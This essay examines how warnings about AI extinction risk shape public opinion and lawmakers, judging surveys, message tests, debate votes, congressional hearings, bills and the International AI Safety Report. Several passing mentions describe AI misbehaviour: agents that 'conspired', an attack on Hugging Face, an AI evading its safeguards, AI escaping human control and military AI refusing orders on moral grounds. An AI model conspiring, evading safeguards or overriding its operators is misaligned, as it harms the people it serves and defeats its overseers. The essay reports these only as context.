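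Hoes and Gilardi also found that people in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of both kinds of harm similarly. This is more likely because the scale is too short than because people think losing control of AI would be no worse than biased decisions or lost jobs. Someone who rates mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

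In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer worried about extinction concludes from the paper that the claim that long-term risks distract people from present problems "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* make people less alert to present problems.

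Her caution is justified, because concern about a harm is different from attention to it. The survey reminded everybody of bias and job losses by asking about them, but a newspaper editor with one front page, or a parliament with time for one AI law, has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding counts against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lennard could still be right about those even if every number in the table is correct.

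### Articles about benefits and articles about risks

A full article may affect opinion more than a headline does, because it is longer. In May 2024, American researchers gave 829 people a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 people one about its risks. Both articles were a little over 400 words and covered the same topics, such as jobs, health care and education. A control group of 1,330 people read only the one-sentence definition of AI that all three groups saw.

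The journal *Science Communication* published the results in 2025. The table shows how far each article moved answers on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with the control group.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
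| Is federal regulation important? | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Does science solve more problems than it creates? | no clear effect | −0.22 |
| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | no clear effect | +0.31 |

The paper gives identical figures for the questions about benefits outweighing risks and about further development, which may be a copying error. If the figures are correct, the article about risks shifted people's opinions two to three times as much as the article about benefits. It also made them more sceptical of science in general.

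Bad news may persuade people more than good news, or the risks article may have been the more convincing piece of writing, since there was only one article of each kind. Each article also combined many arguments, so the researchers could not tell which of them worked. The risks article was mostly about everyday matters such as surveillance, medical errors and children who no longer learn to write, so the results provide little evidence about how warnings of extinction affect opinion.

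The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Nobody in the control group could be removed for this reason, so the people left in the article groups may have been more patient on average. This affects comparisons with the control group more than comparisons between the two articles.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), tested single sentences, sometimes with pictures. The effects were much smaller than a full article seems able to produce. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a sentence about progress, and 55% after one that mentioned "the end of humanity". The pessimistic sentence again had the larger effect, a drop of 3 points.

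Describing AI in human terms may do little to make a warning more frightening. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after they read passages that made AI sound more or less like a person, and any immediate effects were modest. Hinton's remark that OpenAI's agents "conspired" may therefore have frightened people mainly because of what the agents did.

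If pessimistic articles are more persuasive than optimistic ones, a public that read equal amounts of both would become gloomier. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But people also see what AI does at work and in their children's schools, so the surveys cannot show that the articles caused these views.

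### Which messages people say would make them act

A message can convince people without getting them to do anything. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last among the themes in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

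This method measures only how messages compare with one another. One theme would have ranked first and another last whether all 18 messages had persuaded people to sign petitions or none had. The study did not include a control group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues sometimes describe the choice as which message would make people act and sometimes as which was most "compelling", and people may answer those questions differently.

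Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One very unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Other messages about extinction might also have done better than the three tested.

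The paper is openly a guide for campaigners. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want public pressure for stricter AI rules. They hope that rules such as independent audits, inspired by worries about jobs and children, will also protect people from catastrophe. They take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about it do badly in the test. But they had already argued that campaigners should talk about concrete harms, and they present the test as validating that argument.

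Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death. Their data fit this poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death on a huge scale, did better than messages about extinction, and the stories about children that moved people most in focus groups were about suicide. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits better. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for either explanation in the case of AI.

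Existential risk could have scored low even if people believe the warnings. A parent may think there is a 20% chance that AI ends humanity and still see no point in a petition about it, because they cannot imagine what the petition would change. The same parent might immediately sign a petition about chatbots for children.

The paper also relied on a June 2025 survey in five countries, in which people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. That may no longer be true in the United States. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a Chapman University survey found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. That survey measured fear rather than how people rank problems, but these fears are closer to the paper's concrete themes than to extinction.

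### Arguments with and without counterarguments

Grace and Young tested the argument from expert opinion in AI Impacts' small poll, which covered about 570 Americans in four rounds. They also tested reasoned arguments for existential risk, and these too could move people in the opposite direction from the one intended.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, one argument was that people will build capable AI without working out how to give it goals compatible with human welfare. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists several replies, including that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. In this round, people's estimates fell in 21 cases and rose in 7. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

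In the main round, which had no counterarguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, with roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap that large between the two groups about 6% of the time, so even this small rise is uncertain.

The counterarguments therefore seem to have made a difference, but Grace and Young removed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw them, and other things may have changed between rounds too. The answer format also mattered, since people gave lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because a "<1%" button made a tiny probability seem like a respectable answer.

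The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as powerful tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a hostile new species or agent were less effective. The message test found a similar pattern, with familiar dangers more effective than unfamiliar ones. However, so few people read each argument that the ranking of the arguments could easily be due to chance.

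The results for the control argument, which was about music production, are a reason to be cautious about the rest. It had nothing to do with extinction, yet people found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It was third from last at raising estimates. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### Why a before-and-after study needs a control group

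An older study shows what can go wrong without such a control. *Paper Summary* describes a survey of 500 American and Dutch people by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these risks. Participants watched a video or read an article, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

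The videos and articles may not have caused all of the 6.8-point rise. People who have just watched a warning can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Being asked twice may make people think they should change their answer. People who first answered 1% also have much more room to go up than down, so even careless second answers could raise the average.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 6.8-point rise the warnings caused. Suppose that another group had watched an unrelated video between the two surveys, and that its average had risen from 13.5% to 16.5%. The warnings would then account for only 6.8 − 3 = 3.8 points. This group's numbers are invented, and a real comparison group might have shown no rise at all.

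The same problem can affect optimistic or neutral messages. In a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered questions about AI, read one of five definitions of it as a tool that finds patterns in data, and answered again. Their understanding improved, and the institute concluded that seeing a definition was enough to improve it. But all five groups saw a definition, so answering the questions twice might also have contributed to the improvement. The institute's later experiments on how to talk about bias in AI, which involved 7,867 American adults, did include people who read nothing.

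### Two live events

Audience votes at live events have the same weakness, and they attract more publicity than most experiments. The 2023 Munk Debate and the March 2026 Harvard talk seem to give opposite results.

| | Munk Debate | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Two speakers on each side | One speaker, with a moderator who raised objections |
| Question | Does AI research pose an existential threat? | What is the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment? |
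| Before | 67% yes | Median 50% |
| After | 64% yes | Median 70% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the vote swung 3 points their way. But the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email. Von Wendt first saw a final figure of 61%, which the organisers later replaced with 64%.

The swing could have happened without anyone changing their mind. If 50% of those who had voted no answered the email, but only 44% of those who had voted yes did, the yes share would fall from 67% to 64%. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people voted the second time.

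People can also underestimate how many minds a debate changed. On 28 June, Munk Debates wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. If 10 in every 100 people had switched from yes to no and 7 from no to yes, 17% would have changed sides, but the yes vote would have dropped by only 3 points. A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who became much less sure but didn't switch sides. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were willing to change their minds, but the votes don't show how many did.

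Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35. Soares and Kestin also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped to report how persuasive his own event was. They published their methods and limitations in detail, but a separate team would have been better placed to judge the event's effect.

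Most people's answers did not change, even though the median rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range again, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate, which Soares and Kestin calculated from the middle of each range, rose by about 6 points.

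The contrast between newcomers and self-described experts depends on even fewer people. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved, all of them up. Only two of the ten experts moved, both down, so their result could be due to chance. Across the whole group, greater familiarity went with smaller increases, which is stronger evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade.

Debates may reassure people and talks may frighten them, which would fit AI Impacts' result with counterarguments. These two events can't establish that, because they also differed in their speakers, audiences and questions, and AI had advanced a great deal in the nearly three years between them. The Harvard question included the assumption that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded".

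Neither audience was much like the general public. The Harvard audience started at a median of 50%, compared with 11% in AI Impacts' poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees filled in both surveys.

This makes it hard to predict what everyone else believes to begin with and how the talk would affect them. Most people know less about AI risk than the Harvard audience did, so the same talk might change their views more, or they might soon stop listening. We can't tell which from this audience, because people who would have been bored didn't attend.

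### How long the effects last and whether people act

The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read or heard a message. A shift in opinion matters much less if it fades within a day than if it lasts until an election. Georgiadis did not study how long her participants' new estimates lasted, but the summary of her paper cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. In that case, at most 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain.

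Outside an experiment, people also hear more than one message. Weekly warnings might have a much larger effect than a single article, or people might get used to them. Replies from the other side could also cancel out the effect, as AI Impacts' first round suggests. So a small effect from five headlines does not show that years of coverage have had a small effect.

There is even less evidence about whether these messages change what people do. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the article about risks lowered support for AI development by 0.67 points but raised the importance people gave to regulation by only 0.21. Both results measure opinions rather than actions. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only what people believed. The message test asked which messages would make people act but did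 not check whether anyone did.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes it as puzzling that people fear AI and keep using it. In the October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and has practically no effect on the risk of extinction, so continuing to use it is not evidence that the fear is insincere. Whether frightened people vote differently, give money or write to their representatives would be better evidence, but none of these studies measured that.

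## How policymakers learn what experts think

Legislators hear about AI risk in letters from frightened voters, but they also question experts at hearings, read reports, talk to lobbyists and ask chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In it, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Chatbots draw on what people have published, so an official who asks one what experts think may just get the most prominent researchers' views again.

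### What officials believe

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) compares two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. The first, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, a year later, had 504. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| What local officials thought | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
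| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Different people answered each time, but a change in party mix can't explain the growing support for regulation, because the second group contained slightly more Republicans. Officials seem to have become gloomier about AI in general, but their expectations about particular effects, such as on jobs or surveillance, did not change significantly. Each official saw only some of the questions about particular effects, so Hatz and colleagues could have missed modest changes.

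The second survey took place in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. Those warnings may have influenced officials, but so may six months of ChatGPT, and the surveys can't separate the two. Hatz and colleagues also ran one small experiment, but it didn't test the influence of experts. They asked some officials to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100, which had no clear effect on the officials' outlook.

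These results are now mainly of historical interest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of people closer to national policy. The survey, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, covered 111 national security practitioners, about 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government.

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Yet most put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1%. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third saw at least a 10% chance of losing control but a chance of extinction below 1%. They must have taken "outside human control" to mean a situation people could survive, perhaps because people could regain control later.

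Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and what chance of such a catastrophe society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner nevertheless refer to "a majority of respondents".

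Even among the 56 respondents, only 45% put the risk clearly above the limit they considered acceptable. Another 16% chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their estimate could have been slightly below their limit. The remaining 39% put the risk below their limit.

The sample is also unlikely to represent national security officials in general. The think tank recruited respondents through professional contacts, and 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey. Respondents finished the survey before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, so they may be more worried now.

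Both surveys measure what officials believe, but neither shows that experts' statements caused those beliefs. Officials also have worries that don't come from the debate about extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable where members of a House subcommittee discussed their fears. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-made pornographic images of real people, and a third about military AI refusing to take lethal action on moral grounds.

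Politicians' public statements are a poor substitute for a survey of their beliefs. *What Washington Says About AGI* scored members of Congress on how much concern about existential risk their statements reflected. The results looked mostly like noise, although most of the highest scorers were Democrats. A politician may privately fear extinction but talk only about competition with China because voters and colleagues take that more seriously.

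### Whether expert evidence changes officials' minds

Politicians could be harder to persuade than other people because they have parties and donors to please, or easier because a bad decision may hurt the people who elect them. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested this by presenting established expert findings on three policy disputes to American local and state policymakers. The policymakers moved towards the evidence whether it suited Republicans or Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published results almost perfectly replicable.

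The strength of the evidence also seems to matter. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which 232 local officials read about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from a single small study or an anecdote, barely changed it.

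An official could accept surveys of AI researchers as strong evidence of what researchers believe without treating a 5% chance of extinction as an established finding.

One experiment with legislators was about AI, but it measured their attention, not their beliefs. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and others only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

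Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the description of the think tank, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar. The increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had engaged with the think tank description (an invented figure), about 6.4% would have engaged with the expert information.

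Nobody seems to have run the most important experiment here, which would randomly assign legislators or their staff to receive different testimony about AI risk and then ask what they themselves believe. For example, most experts could be worried in one version and divided in the other. Lee's results suggest that legislators might respond, but the policymakers in his study read about established findings, not disputed forecasts.

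### Whom lawmakers hear from

At US congressional hearings, the majority party usually chooses most of the witnesses. Two Senate hearings in 2023 show how much this choice can matter. In July, a Judiciary subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell, who have all warned of catastrophe. In September, LeCun was one of three witnesses before the Intelligence Committee. A senator who attended only the first hearing could easily have concluded that leading researchers agree about the danger. Inviting one speaker from each side might not have solved the problem, since that can create false balance, as it does in the news.

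Private briefings can be just as selective. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. These were sensible guests for a meeting about dangers, but the line-up could not have shown senators how many researchers disagree with Hinton.

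Universities teach lawmakers about AI too. The programme for Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes sessions on data, chips and making AI safe and robust. Someone who learned about AI at the boot camp in August might have a different idea of what AI researchers think about most from someone who first heard about it at Sanders' briefing in September, even if every speaker at both events was accurate.

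Congress used to have its own body for this kind of advice. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee heads requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Either party would have found it hard to dismiss a report as the other's propaganda when both had approved it.

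Officials without in-house experts have to rely more on companies. Many of the national security practitioners described this as one of the most serious gaps in the government's understanding of AI. One warned that companies could use this dependence to put profit above the public interest. A government that can't test unreleased systems has no way to check what companies tell it about them.

Experts from outside both parties and the industry have had some influence in state legislatures. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Compromise was common at first, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Experts could lose this influence if legislators start to see them as allies of one party, a risk for scientists who campaign for a particular bill.

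### How experts were used for and against two bills

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they base their case on recent incidents and on what AI companies have admitted or promised. They cite, for example, pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop or pause under certain conditions, but they name no independent scientist.

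The order of events suggests that expert opinion served partly to support a decision the sponsors had already made. They announced the ban five days before Coxon resigned, nine days before Amodei's essay and almost two weeks before the senators' briefing. The September warnings therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though they may have won it some support.

The 2023 pause letter gave legislators a list of names to cite later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited it in a bill to halt new AI data centres. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill opens with warnings from company heads and from the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by the letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium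 Act*, names Elon Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell among the people behind the letter.

When Sanders and Casar unveiled the full superintelligence bill on 23 September, they had endorsements from experts and AI company employees. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, while Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. As with open letters, people with different estimates of the risk could support the same bill.

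The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it did, a board of AI experts would advise the new agency, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, unlike the conditional ban in the 2025 superintelligence statement.

Opponents of AI laws cite experts as well. In August 2024, Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, came out against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. She cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued that the bill would harm innovation. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked Li and other experts to help develop an alternative.

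Li mainly objected to the bill's side effects, such as the burden on academics and small developers. Someone could share that objection and still think catastrophe quite likely. Both sides could truthfully say that famous AI scientists supported them, but legislators could not tell from the names whether the scientists disagreed about the danger or about the law.

### One number, a distribution or separate groups

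An adviser who summarises divided opinion as a single probability can end up describing a view that hardly anyone holds, although one figure is quick to read and easy to compare with other risks. In the national security survey, the median estimate for losing control was 33%, which lay between two clusters of answers, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. An official who saw only the median might think most practitioners put the odds at about one in three.

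Showing the whole distribution of experts' answers reveals disagreement that an average would hide. Brandt and Segal did this in a simple form in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They asked foreign policy experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few actors to be able to do so, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few answers fell in between, so an average would have described a future that almost none of the experts expected.

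Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents probably split because one group expects progress to keep depending on ever more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make powerful AI smaller and cheaper. This explanation is more useful to a government than the percentages alone, because officials can track whether the cost of building leading systems rises or falls. But the respondents were foreign policy specialists and the question is largely about engineering, so the 54% is weak evidence that AI will spread.

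A distribution also makes it easier to pick a convenient number. A minister who wants to regulate can quote the people who answered 75%, and an opponent can quote those who answered 15%. Reporting results separately for each kind of expert limits this somewhat, because readers can see whether an extreme view is common in any group.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimates, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups may agree much more closely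 about moderate disasters than about extinction, although four years of progress in AI could also have changed their views.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a far larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. Experts gave one answer assuming that AI progresses slowly and is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

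| Catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Forecasts like these separate two questions that a single probability combines, how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it would then be. Suppose an expert agrees with both medians for 2100 and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress. Their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Another expert who thinks rapid progress is 75% likely would arrive at 8%, although the two agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress is. (The institute's panel usually also considers a moderate scenario, which this example leaves out.)

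The table does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world in which AI progresses slowly may also differ in other ways, such as having governments that already cooperate. Forcing a slowdown would not automatically bring those other advantages.

In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The answer depends partly on how governments behave, which officials may be able to judge better than AI researchers can.

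Experts' written reasons can still give a misleading picture, depending on who selects them. Members of Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI risks over several rounds and explained their ratings in comments. The researchers published three to five excerpts for each risk, choosing them partly because they reflected a pattern across several experts. This stops an unusual view from being mistaken for the panel's, but it could also leave out an important problem that only one expert noticed.

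### Reports written for governments

Governments can also ask experts to agree on a text. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments backed what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, and about 100 experts contributed to each. Its obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, but the two work quite differently.

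| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Independent experts under one chair | Scientists chosen mostly from government nominations |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| How it expresses uncertainty | Mostly descriptions in words | Fixed terms for confidence and probability |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

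In the IPCC's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. A minister can therefore tell whether a cautious sentence reflects thin evidence or a dispute between scientists.

The International AI Safety Report mostly describes disagreements among experts. The 2025 edition said that expert opinion on losing control of AI varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. An official who reads this learns that serious researchers hold all three views, but not how many hold each one.

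Copying the IPCC's scale would probably not help much. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has comparable records for AI that surpasses humans. Calling a loss of control "unlikely" in a precise, official sense could make a guess look like a measurement. However, the authors could have placed survey results beside their descriptions and noted who had answered.

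A government that has approved a report line by line will find it awkward to reject a sentence later, but governments with something to lose can press for weaker wording before they approve it. The experts who write the AI report have the final say over its text, so governments can't weaken it as easily, but they can ignore it more easily. The IPCC's cycle of five to seven years would be far too slow for AI, since a report on what AI could do in 2021 would have been of little use in 2026.

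Bengio's role as chair could worry readers who think he is too pessimistic, since a chair can influence which evidence gets the most space. The large number of authors and the advisers from about 30 countries provide some protection against this. But advisers who comment on a draft are not a representative sample of researchers, so readers can't tell from the report alone how typical its balance of views is.

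### Whether to state common ground first

Brandt and Segal report what their experts agree on before reporting their split over frontier AI. More than 80% expect the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expect regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

Reports have good reason to present what experts agree on before what they dispute. Officials have little time, and many decisions do not depend on the disputed questions. The national security practitioners disagreed widely about the odds of losing control, but 96% thought that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could adopt that rule without settling whether the chance of losing control is 15% or 75%. The climate experiments also suggest that people support action less when they see experts disagree, so a report that opens with disagreement could delay measures that both sides want.

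The points experts agree on are not always the most important ones. Suppose nine of ten engineers think a dam is safe, and the tenth has found a crack. A summary that begins "engineers broadly agree" would be accurate, but relying on it could get people killed. A policymaker needs to know what the tenth engineer found, how the other nine explain it, and what an inspection would cost. A researcher who has seen an AI system evade its safeguards may be in the tenth engineer's position.

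A summary can hide experts' doubts about AI risk. If most members of a panel think catastrophe is a serious possibility, their report may open with that view and leave the sceptics' arguments for a late chapter. Legislators who never read that chapter can't judge whether the sceptics are right, and might ban a useful technology without learning why some experts thought the danger was exaggerated.

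Authors can also reach agreement by using vaguer wording, as with open letters. Nearly all of Brandt and Segal's experts agreed that the future of frontier AI is highly uncertain, which is true and worth knowing but does not help a government decide what to do.

The order matters less if the first sentence covers both agreement and disagreement. Brandt and Segal do this in their introduction, writing that the experts "disagreed on almost everything" before turning to what they agreed on. An official who stopped reading there would not think the survey had found a consensus about AI's future.

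AI panels could publish dissents as the US Supreme Court does. The majority's opinion sets out the Court's decision, and justices who disagree can publish their reasons under their own names. Panel members could use dissents to record both warnings and doubts about AI risk. Officials would see how many members disagreed and could check the dissenters' evidence themselves, though some company researchers might only be willing to dissent anonymously.
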